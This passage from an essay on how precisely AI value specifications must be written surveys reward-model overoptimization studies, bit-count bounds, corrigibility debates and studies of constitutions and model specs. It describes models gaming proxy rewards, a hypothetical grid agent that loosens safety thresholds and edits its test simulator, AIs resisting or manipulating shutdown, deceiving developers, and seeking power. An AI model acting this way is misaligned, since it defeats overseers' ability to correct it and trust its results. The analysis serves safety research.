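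If b is larger than a, the result can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average true value is −m/4, so options with higher ratings are worse on average. Such a proxy is bad for weak optimizers too. With bell curves, a proxy can't help at first and then do harm, because the average true value changes in the same direction as the rating rises, however strong the optimization.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, strong selection on the proxy pushes the true value below average, which is worse than a return to average. True values are never below 0 and average 1, and the least valuable options have the largest errors. In one version, options rated above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. Surprisingly, lighter tails make the true value fall faster here, because of how the example ties the size of the errors to the true value. How much selection a proxy can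 tolerate therefore depends on which options it overrates, as well as how large the errors are.

### Overoptimization in experiments

The standard experiment on this question is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough text would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

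The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

- For best-of-n selection, the gain was d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, it was d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. According to the formulas, the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000, about 16 bits of selection.

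Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. A larger language model didn't reach its peak gold score any sooner. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, so bit counts can't be compared between methods. KL divergence also includes changes in the model that have nothing to do with the reward.

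In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the optimizer's capability instead. They built four environments with flawed rewards and changed the agents' model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply, so testing a specification on a slightly weaker agent might not reveal the problem.

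Experiments on newer models have found similar declines. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. The proxy was a weaker AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a stronger judge graded the answers every 20 training steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias in its grading couldn't make its score fall while the weaker judge's score rose.

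Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, the final score was then about 53%, although the peak hardly changed. Using a shorter specification at each step gave a better final result, apparently because the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time.

The decline can also start early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a low value did not rule out a large drop in accuracy. That figure may be an average per token, in which case the change over a whole answer would be larger. By the end of the run, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

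### How much selection can the data support?

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the problem as choosing among options whose true values follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons between pairs of options and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

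σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of the options that suit a given request, and K and the logarithm are in natural units (one is about 1.44 bits). Optimizing beyond roughly log(pM) gains nothing, because the data can't tell the optimizer which of the remaining options are better. Each further bit of useful selection takes about twice as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. When the comparisons had no noise, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, and both fitted much better than a straight line. If p is 1, this 500-fold increase in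 data raises the theoretical limit by about a third, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

With ideal use of the data, the gain in this model levels off and never falls. Declines like those in the experiments come from proxies that give confident ratings to options the data barely covers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that the gain inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. This can't hold for every proxy, because light-tailed, independent errors don't cause a decline.

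*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that how well a proxy works depends much more on its accuracy among the best answers than on its average accuracy. If so, a rough description of poor options is enough as long as none of them gets a high rating, as with the earlier proxy that described only a few good futures.

### How extreme does the optimization have to be?

Carlsmith thinks optimization has to be somewhat extreme for slight differences in values to matter. Average and total utilitarianism, for example, recommend many of the same actions in everyday life, and only an unusually thorough search finds the cases where they lead to very different futures. He leaves open how much optimization it takes for a given difference to matter.

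Carlsmith also doubts the usual argument that a very capable AI will pursue any goal to the limit, since it might have several goals, or goals that a small amount of resources would mostly satisfy. But people with very capable AI might choose to optimize hard themselves. He finds it puzzling how a less optimized future could be better. The tables above give cases where it is, though this can happen only when the specification is imperfect.

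The experiments can't show how much optimization is too much. Those that choose among finished answers apply at most 13 to 16 bits, whereas an AI that makes many small choices over months could apply thousands. The experiments also use reward models much smaller than the best current systems, and a better proxy might withstand far more selection.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead ask how many bits a specification needs if the optimizer is as strong as possible. Their answer is the product of two numbers. The first grows with how hard it is to identify an acceptable outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest chance that any single outcome has of being possible. The 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance what the AI will be able to bring about, so the specification has to be right about many fallbacks.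 If acceptable means a value of 0.5 and optimizing an arbitrary goal gives about 0.001, the first number is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the specification then needs at least 4 million bits.

This assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one is good doesn't help predict whether another is. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with equal value. They argue that p would be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems doubtful for broad groups. "Everyone in the town has clean water" covers a vast number of specific outcomes, and an AI may well be able to reach one of them even if most are impossible. If every group had a 50% chance of being reachable, the minimum would be 8 bits instead of 4 million.

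They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. For any number of bits above zero, optimizing some proxy to some limited strength does better than acting without any information, provided that some of the uninformed options are better than others. An AI that acts at random is nearly harmless in their model. A robot with an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world.

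### A wider range of actions

A chatbot might be safe even if a robot with the same goals and the same understanding of the world wasn't. The robot can bring about more situations, including some in which its goals conflict with human values. It also has more actions to choose from. A robot with ten joints that can each take 16 positions has 40 bits of choice at every step, while a chatbot that can only answer yes or no has one.

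Adding options can't lower the highest rating available, but it can raise or lower the true value of the top-rated option. If Niel's assistant could also order custom-built bikes, she might get him a better bike, or one that meets his whole request but has no brakes.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. An agent with the same reward but no access to the thresholds or the simulator would have to reduce outages in some other way.

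If people can put most of their values into words, an AI that handles those values well in text may understand them well enough for other settings too. But a strong optimizer also needs a measure of value that stays accurate in the unusual situations it searches through, and camera images or physical movements may offer many more ways to fool that measure than text does. An AI that accepts correction may need less accuracy in any of these settings.

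The line between chatbots and robots isn't sharp, since a language model that can run code or persuade people already has a wide range of actions without a body. Under Taylor's limit, a quantilizer won't take an action that people have never taken and that the trusted distribution gives a probability of zero. This preserves the guarantee, but the AI can't use new abilities until someone extends the trusted distribution to include them.

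## What counts as good enough

How accurate a specification has to be also depends on what kind of outcome people would settle for. Arguments about AI usually assume one of four standards, often without stating it, and each sets a different tolerance:

| Standard | What it protects | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | People's survival and their freedom from extreme suffering | Fewest, and none if the AI may simply do nothing |
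| A future most people would welcome | Health, safety, freedom and other things that most people already agree on | More, though a great variety of futures would pass |
| A future near the best possible | Nearly all the value that anyone could achieve, including kinds nobody has thought of yet | Probably the most |
| Values no further from ours than another decent person's | Whatever one decent person's ideal future would preserve for another | Depends on how much people differ |

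An AI that switches itself off immediately meets the first standard whatever people value, unless a catastrophe was already on its way. The AI needs bits about human values when it also has to be useful, because it then has to tell safe ways of being useful from dangerous ones. Some catastrophes are also much worse than others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures in which humans go extinct could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. A specification that rules out only extinction would also allow a future in which humans survive in misery.

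The second standard depends on who judges and when. A future could delight 70% of people and be terrible for the other 30%. An AI could also meet the standard by changing people until they welcomed whatever it had done, so the judges should be people it hasn't manipulated.

A near-best future might still appal most people alive today, as Yudkowsky's galaxy of strange beings could. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a future they would love could fall far short of the best. So the third standard may not need more bits than the second. We could infer that it does only if every future that met the third also met the second.

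The effect of the chosen standard also depends on the world. Accepting half of the best value instead of 99% saves over 2,600 bits in the forgiving world with 1,000 considerations, but none in the unforgiving one.

### Other people as a benchmark

People already leave much of the future to others whose values differ from theirs, such as voters, employers and their own adult children, so it may seem unreasonable to ask more of an AI than of them.

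The more people differ, the fewer bits this standard takes, because it protects less of the value each person could have had. Suppose that in the forgiving world, one person's ideal future would give another person 90% of the value they could have had. An AI then needs 1,198 bits to do as well. If people differ so much that the figure is only 50%, 208 bits are enough.

The number of bits needed also depends on the source, the distribution from which values are drawn. Suppose the weights that possible minds place on things vary 100 times as widely as the weights people place on them. By the Gaussian formula, getting as close to a person as people typically are to each other then takes about 6 bits per weight. A builder who starts from an average person's values needs no additional bits to get that close.

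In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether people would pass the test that pessimists set for AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two sets of values can agree closely about familiar options and still come apart over extreme ones.
2. An optimizer strong enough to search the extreme options will therefore end up somewhere that is no better, by the other set of values, than a place picked at random.
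3. Nothing in the first two steps is specific to AI or says how big the difference in values has to be.
4. People's values differ, perhaps even after a lot of reflection.
5. So if one person's values shaped the future this intensely, the result would be nearly worthless to most other people.

Carlsmith gives some evidence for the fourth step. Yudkowsky treats endless repetition and life in a convincing simulation as futures that have lost almost everything of value, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with them. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about a lot with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' might be empty. Even classical utilitarians could split into groups that define perfect pleasure slightly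 differently.

Carlsmith also borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco area's railway, it makes no difference which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland. If you stay on, the Red Line takes you to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral systems agree about theft and charity because people designed them to fit the same everyday cases.

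Taken to its limit, the argument would even stop people from trusting their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that many people would produce futures far better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who agrees has to say where the argument goes wrong, and the possible replies have different consequences for the tolerance:

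| Reply | What it implies for the tolerance | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| People's values would converge if they reflected | Starting values can differ as much as people's do, but final values may still have to be almost exact | Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended |
| People are similar enough to each other, but AIs are not similar enough to people | It lies somewhere between the two distances | Nobody has shown that shared genes, bodies and cultures make people similar enough |
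| People's selfish desires are cheap to satisfy, so shared concerns would decide what happens to the rest | It is wide for any value that a modest amount of resources satisfies | An AI's desires might be cheap to satisfy too |
| Nobody gets to optimize the whole future unchecked | It depends on what everyone else can prevent | AI may upset the balance of power |
| The conclusion is right | It is almost zero, even for people | Few people believe this about their friends |

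The fourth reply seems the most important in practice. People get along partly because of laws, rivals and limited resources, and they have never had to learn how their neighbours would act as all-powerful dictators. One commenter on the essay added that if more powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better for any one of them than a world of 8 billion. This is a fair point about agents who trade and obey the same laws, but it's less reassuring about agents that could take everything.

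The benchmark can still rule out some combinations of views. Someone who would happily let a thoughtful stranger optimize the future can't also think that every slight difference in values is fatal. But they can think that an AI's differences would be worse than a stranger's of the same size, because errors in some directions do far more damage than others. For example, two people might disagree about how much novelty a good life needs, while an AI might be wrong about whether anyone is conscious. Carlsmith doesn't measure how far apart people's values are, so the benchmark doesn't yet give a number for D.

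### Errors that people can repair

All four standards so far treat a specification as final. If people can correct it later, the first version doesn't need to be nearly as accurate.

The weight of privacy against safety is a simple case. Suppose a programmer starts the AI at 0.5, and after each decision someone tells it whether the weight was too high or too low. Each answer halves the remaining range and so supplies one bit. After seven answers, the weight is as accurate as if the programmer had specified all seven bits at the start. The first specification needed no information about this person's view of privacy, but it had to make the AI ask, act on the answers and avoid doing anything irreversible in the meantime.

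AI safety researchers call an AI that accepts and supports correction "corrigible". Paul Christiano, a researcher in the field, uses the word broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). It covers an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that such an AI doesn't have to share people's values exactly:

1. Suppose an AI knows its overseer's preferences only approximately.
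2. Even so, it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to get better.
3. If it acts on the overseer's preferences, it will therefore help to improve the approximation, both in itself and in any successor it builds.
4. So a whole neighbourhood of imperfect starting points leads towards the same place.

Christiano calls this neighbourhood a basin of attraction, like the land around a lake that drains into it. On this view, small mistakes in AI development tend to be corrected, whereas the usual view is that they tend to lead to failure.

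Christiano thinks the necessary knowledge is fairly easy to learn. An AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie. He contrasts this with an AI that has its own long-term goals and accepts correction only because doing so serves them. If those goals differ even slightly from the overseer's, the two can become adversaries. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still move it out of the basin, and that a learned model of the overseer might fail in unfamiliar situations.

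### Sending the bits in stages

Information theory has a similar idea called successive refinement. A sender first transmits a coarse description and later adds bits that make it more accurate. A source is successively refinable if the two stages together need no more bits than sending the accurate description all at once.

Weights that follow bell curves have this property when distortion is the squared error. For 100 weights, the sender can transmit 100 bits now, for a typical error of 0.5, and 232 later to reduce it to 0.1, without wasting any. The unforgiving world nearly has it too. Naming a list of 100 candidates takes about 69 bits, and saying which 20 of them are necessary takes another 69, for the same total of 138 as naming the 20 directly. With some other sources, the best coarse description isn't a useful start on the best accurate one, so working in stages takes extra bits.

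This supports part of Christiano's picture, because it shows that an early approximation needn't waste effort. But the comparison with AI has serious limits:

- The receiver in information theory always accepts the second message. An AI might not, and the bits that make it do so aren't part of R(D).
- Nothing happens between the two messages. An AI acts on the coarse description while it waits, so the tolerance for irreversible mistakes has to be small from the start.
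- The sender knows the true values exactly. People are often unsure of theirs, and may change their minds in ways they would later regret.

If an AI can be corrected, its values therefore need several tolerances instead of one. Its view of privacy can start out very rough, but its willingness to accept correction has to be more accurate from the start.

### Objections to the basin

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai considers people's own mistakes. An overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against it or prefer advisers who flatter them. A corrigible AI would then help the overseer act on those mistakes. For the outcome to be good, people's values need a basin of attraction as well, so that the overseer and the AI together move towards better values over time. Dai adds that such a basin might also rescue an AI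 that tries to learn human values directly, which would remove some of corrigibility's advantage. One commenter suggested that the basin may be wide in some dimensions and narrow in others. Another saw corrigibility's main benefit as avoiding a permanent commitment to the wrong values, but Dai replied that an overseer with bad judgment could make such a commitment anyway.

Another objection is that if an AI defers to people only because it is uncertain what they want, it will stop deferring once it is confident enough. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its plan is a mistake that would lose 100 points, and the delay from asking first would lose 1 point. Asking would save only 0.1 points on average, so the AI goes ahead without asking. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but an AI that is equally confident and wrong about what people want will do the same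 calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is sure people want a universe of paperclips and is uncertain only about their favourite colour.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the authors of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that highly intelligent AIs will accept correction at all. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces part of the book's online resources, in which they describe years of failed attempts to solve a small version of the problem. Let U₁ score how well an AI follows instructions and U₂ how cleanly it shuts down. The task is to design an AI that switches from U₁ to U₂ when someone presses a button, without trying to influence whether they press it. (The scores below are only for illustration.)

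1. An AI that cares only about U₁ will try to prevent the press, because shutting down would lower its score.
2. One could give it a combined goal, which is U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. But if it expects 60 points from following instructions and 90 from shutting down, it gains by scaring someone into pressing.
3. One could rescale the goals so that it expects 75 points from each. The incentive then disappears until a setback reduces what it can expect from following instructions to 50 points, after which it wants the press again.

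Yudkowsky and Soares report that several mathematicians worked on this at workshops and nobody had a really good idea. They stress that shutdown is one case of a general problem, which is getting an AI to incorporate one more yes-or-no answer from people into its preferences. In the privacy example, the AI did this seven times without difficulty because it had no stake in the answers.

Christiano's proposal avoids the puzzle by changing what the AI cares about. His AI turns off because its overseer currently wants it to, so nobody has to balance two goals against each other. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) focuses on the separate question of whether training can reliably produce such an AI.

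Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but have to promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders can find and fix leaks and poor steering on the lake. Most of the difficulty is in predicting how the ocean will differ from the lake, which takes theory as well as testing. For an AI, the ocean might be its situation after completing ten large research projects, redesigning parts of itself and thinking hard about why it does what it does. It might then examine its habit of deferring to people for the first time and drop it.

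Developers learn at most one bit from a test with two possible results, and they learn nothing about whether their AI is trustworthy if a trustworthy AI and an untrustworthy one would both pass. Gillen adds that developers can easily remove bad behaviour by training against examples of it, but may only teach the AI to pass the tests. He considers failure nearly guaranteed on the current path, based on his own attempts to list the flaws that testing would miss, though he acknowledges that such lists could mislead in either direction. One commenter pointed out that people usually lose their religion in stages, with doubts along the way, so an AI might report its doubts while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that this sometimes works.

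### Following instructions or running the future

The argument over correction leads to a disagreement about how much error different kinds of AI can tolerate. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, one that people could safely let optimize the whole future even if they couldn't stop it, from a corrigible AI, one that has imperfect values but somehow doesn't take over. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right. He thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that safely follows instructions, and that this goal leaves more room for error.

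Carlsmith's main reason is that a sovereign has to find the best future, whereas an instruction-follower mostly has to recognize and reject forbidden actions. Recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI might still refuse to deceive people whenever deception would be dangerous. Two honest friends may likewise disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still be trustworthy in real ones.

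The rule also has to apply to the AI's current action. Carlsmith has in mind an AI that refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead it to lie five times later, whereas an AI that wanted to minimize its total number of lies might tell the one lie now. In the same way, Carlsmith's AI follows an instruction to shut down even though it can't follow any instructions afterwards. Even if such an AI looked for the most schmonest action available, that action would probably not be taking over the world. Almost any long-term goal, however, gives an AI some reason to seek power. Carlsmith notes that on the standard argument for AI risk, even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over.

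He also lists several ways in which this could fail. The most important is that an AI with an ambitious task may look for a plan that its rules don't quite forbid. Suppose its filter wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 dangerous plans, and that its mistakes are independent of each other:

| Dangerous plans the AI considers | Chance that the filter accepts at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
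| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. It is good enough for an AI that rarely comes across a dangerous plan, but useless for one that searches through a million of them to find one the filter misses. Carlsmith's comparison with recognizing cats therefore works only if the rest of the AI isn't searching hard for gaps in the filter. He hopes that restricting what AIs can do will keep the number of dangerous plans low, at least for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help people make later systems safe.

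Making the rules stricter also has a downside. A big enough reward will outweigh a rule that has too little weight, but giving the rule too much weight may make the AI refuse useful work because of a tiny chance of breaking it.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is the better near-term goal, but they don't expect anyone to achieve it with current methods. They argue that the thinking an AI uses to find clever solutions to hard problems also lets it find ways round a programmer's constraints. Training for corrigibility would probably produce behaviour that looks right in training but is slightly off, and the flaw would grow as the AI became more capable. They also think that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, and that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible would probably break one of those properties.

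They wrote this before Carlsmith's essay, so it isn't a reply to his argument about error tolerance. Carlsmith objects that they mostly establish that an AI's motives will generalize imperfectly, when the issue is whether the imperfections lead to catastrophe in the situations the AI actually meets. He wants a worked-out argument that corrigibility is fragile, like the one that value is fragile. He also points out that current models follow instructions fairly well in situations their training didn't cover, and that people who count the failures as evidence should count the successes too. Those successes are weak evidence of safety if an AI is behaving well in order to deceive its developers, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously.

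Yudkowsky has also said that current technology is too poor to produce the close misses that the fragility thesis describes. He expects an AI whose values look roughly right in training but lead to completely different results in other settings, rather than one that cares about love, novelty and honour but not music. If he is right, a more generous tolerance wouldn't help much, because the errors would still exceed it.

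Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, thinks that relying on AIs smarter than people, with strange motives that nobody understands, would be extremely dangerous even if it worked. He later became a lead author of a real value specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It describes in words the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training.

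### When a near miss is worse

Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that a nearly correct specification could be more dangerous than a hopelessly wrong one. An AI that has learned almost everything about what people value could create a vast number of beings that can suffer and get something important wrong, whereas an AI that cares only about paperclips has no particular reason to create such beings. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that people with many different values have a common interest in preventing suffering on this scale.

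Tomasik gives two examples. In the first, a sign error leads an AI to fill the galaxies it can reach with whatever people hate most. In the second, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates beings with severe depression or anxiety. The second future would contain much less suffering for its size, because the suffering is a side effect.

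In 2016, someone in Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked its IT staff whether a security warning sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, was real. An aide meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas complete gibberish would have done no harm.

In another rough calculation, Tomasik supposes that by default the future will contain one millionth of the suffering that an AI could create. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering can then remove at most that millionth, but if a sign error makes the AI pursue suffering instead, it creates the maximum. The expected effects cancel out if the chance of a sign error is one in a million, and at any higher chance the teaching increases expected suffering.

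The risk of a near miss would then rise and later fall as researchers learn more about how to give AIs human values. There would be no such risk without any of this research, because nobody would aim an AI closely enough at human values to produce a near miss, and perfect research would eliminate the risk again. Whether a little more research reduces the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know.

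The calculation depends on several assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- **The default is mild.** Tomasik himself points out that a paperclip-maximizing AI might simulate suffering creatures as part of its research and have no reason to spare them. An AI that had learned most human values might at least avoid the worst forms of torture.
- **Nobody catches the error.** The OpenAI researchers who accidentally reversed a reward would have noticed it at once if they had been awake. An AI that accepted correction would give people a chance to fix the sign.
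- **Only suffering counts.** Someone who also cares about happiness has to weigh the risk against everything that a well-specified AI could achieve.

The forgiving world shows how much the last assumption matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a sign error makes the optimizer push every consideration in the wrong direction. A specification that would have secured 90% of the best value then produces an outcome 90% as bad as the worst. Here is the expected result, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 100 points:

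| Bits in the specification | Bad outcomes count equally | Bad outcomes count 100 times as much | Bad outcomes count 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 208 | 49 | −0.5 | −451 |
| 1,198 | 88 | −0.9 | −811 |
| 2,826 | 97 | −1.0 | −892 |

In the last two columns, every extra bit of accuracy makes the expected outcome worse. This doesn't contradict rate-distortion theory, in which more bits never increase the lowest achievable distortion, because that result assumes the receiver reads the description correctly. Here the error happens after the description is written.

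The remedy may take very few bits. If the specification includes the sign three times and the optimizer follows the majority, independent 1% errors reverse the outcome only about 0.03% of the time. When bad outcomes count 100 times as much as good ones, these two extra bits raise the 2,826-bit specification's score from −1 point to about 96. But this works only if errors in the copies are independent. Tomasik suggests having several teams write the specification separately, which would catch one team's clerical error but not a mistaken idea of happiness shared by all of them.

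## Measured trade-offs between length and fidelity

The trade-offs described so far come mostly from theorems and invented worlds. Researchers have also measured parts of real trade-offs by changing how much a description contains or how much people report, and checking what was lost. These studies measured agreement with people's judgments, test scores or voters' welfare, so each result has its own kind of distortion. None of them measured how good the future would be under a specification.

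### Compressing judgments into principles

AI developers often collect preference data, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. In constitutional AI, a language model picks instead, guided by a written list of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting from the choices and searching for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. The paper describes the list as a lossy compression of the data. The distortion is the share of choices that the model fails to reproduce.

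Their algorithm asks a language model to suggest principles that might explain each choice. It then groups similar suggestions, tests one from each group and keeps the most accurate. To see how length matters, the researchers made up 30 choices from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry:

| Principles allowed | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
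| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 90% |

Random guessing gets 50%. The improvement slows after five principles, which isn't surprising, since three perfect ones would be enough. These are averages of six runs that varied a lot (from 63% to 100% with three principles), and the test used the same 30 choices that had produced the principles, so the averages give only a rough idea of the steep part of the curve.

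The number of principles is also a poor measure of bits. Thirty two-way choices contain at most 30 bits, and by Shannon's formula it takes only about 13 bits to get 87% of them right. Five ten-word principles take a few hundred bits even when well compressed, so they are longer than the choices they compress and save bits only if they also predict new choices. Principles can also overlap. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to pick the 15 most informative of 58 principles from Anthropic, and four of those 15 are about cultural sensitivity.

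Findeis and colleagues also used real choices from AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs of answers that four people had each judged. They derived principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others, then repeated the experiment with every choice reversed. GPT-4o agreed with the choices this often:

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Real choices | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 73% | 27% |
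| Principles from the data | 68% | 66% |
| No principles, but flip every answer | 28% | 72% |

On the real choices, GPT-4o did slightly better with zero bits of instruction than with a list of principles. It could already roughly predict what people like, and the researchers suggest that the short list made it give less weight to subtler considerations. On the reversed choices, the list helped a great deal, but the one-bit instruction "do the opposite" helped more.

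The same text can also be more effective for one receiver than for another. With one set of principles for the reversed choices, GPT-4o reached 70% agreement and two Claude models reached about 60%. Agreement also depends on whose choices the principles came from. Principles derived from 30 choices by people born in one region raised agreement with those choices from 58% to 77%, while those from another region lowered it to 50%.

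Agreement is also a flawed distortion measure because it counts every recorded choice as correct. One principle in the study favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". In a large collection of chatbot comparisons, it applied to nearly all the choices and correctly predicted 57% of those. Half of the lists for the real AlpacaEval choices included principles favouring wordy or redundant answers. Adding such a principle can lower the measured distortion while moving the description further from what people would endorse.

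### One general principle or many specific ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an early Anthropic experiment on how much a language model can fill in by itself. The researchers wrote four principles against each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, and compared them with nine wordings of one general idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". A language model used the principles to choose one answer from each pair, and the researchers trained preference models, which score answers, on its choices.

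They then tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. The distortion here is the share of questions on which the model scores the risky answer higher. In the cleanest comparison, the models were trained on the same questions and answers, with different principles. The model trained with the general idea did nearly as well on some traits as the one trained with the specific principles. It did worst on answers in which an AI insists on its own identity, preferring the harmless answer almost 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a separate test of ordinary harmful remarks, a preference model trained with the general idea on a broader set of questions beat one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

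The descriptions differ less in length, at nine and twenty sentences, than in how much the receiver has to supply. The general principles worked well only for a preference model with 175 billion parameters, and the average score jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion. The result is a point near the short end of the curve, for a receiver with a lot of prior knowledge. Today's models are much more capable and can probably fill in more.

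An AI may fill in a meaning that people didn't intend. Kundu and colleagues call letting the AI decide what "good for humanity" means a potentially huge problem, because its interpretation will depend on the culture, language and era of its training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before people start using the system. The tests can't reveal much of this bias, because the researchers decided in advance which answers counted as harmless.

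### What a long specification leaves open

Companies now publish much longer specifications. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that these documents fail to settle. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. For example, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

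Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Out of 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced large disagreements across most of the models. Some of that is to be expected, because different companies want different behaviour. Five of the models came from OpenAI, however, and shared one specification, the company's Model Spec. Three AI judges read the whole document and decided by majority whether each of the five answers complied with it:

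| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 18% | 5.1% |

An answer fails here if the judges find it non-compliant or ambiguous. When all five answers failed, Zhang and colleagues often found that principles in the document contradicted each other or were open to several readings. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement was over what the principles meant. An AI that followed one judge's reading perfectly would therefore often fail by another's. Adding text would help only if it settled what the principles meant without raising new questions.

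These requests are deliberately difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday conversations. When very different answers all pass, the researchers count this as a lack of guidance, but the document's writers might have been happy with any of them, in which case the disagreement reflects a generous tolerance and not a loss. The study also tests a document at only one length, so it gives one point towards the long end of the curve and doesn't show how much a longer or shorter version would change the results.

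### The shortest program that reaches a target score

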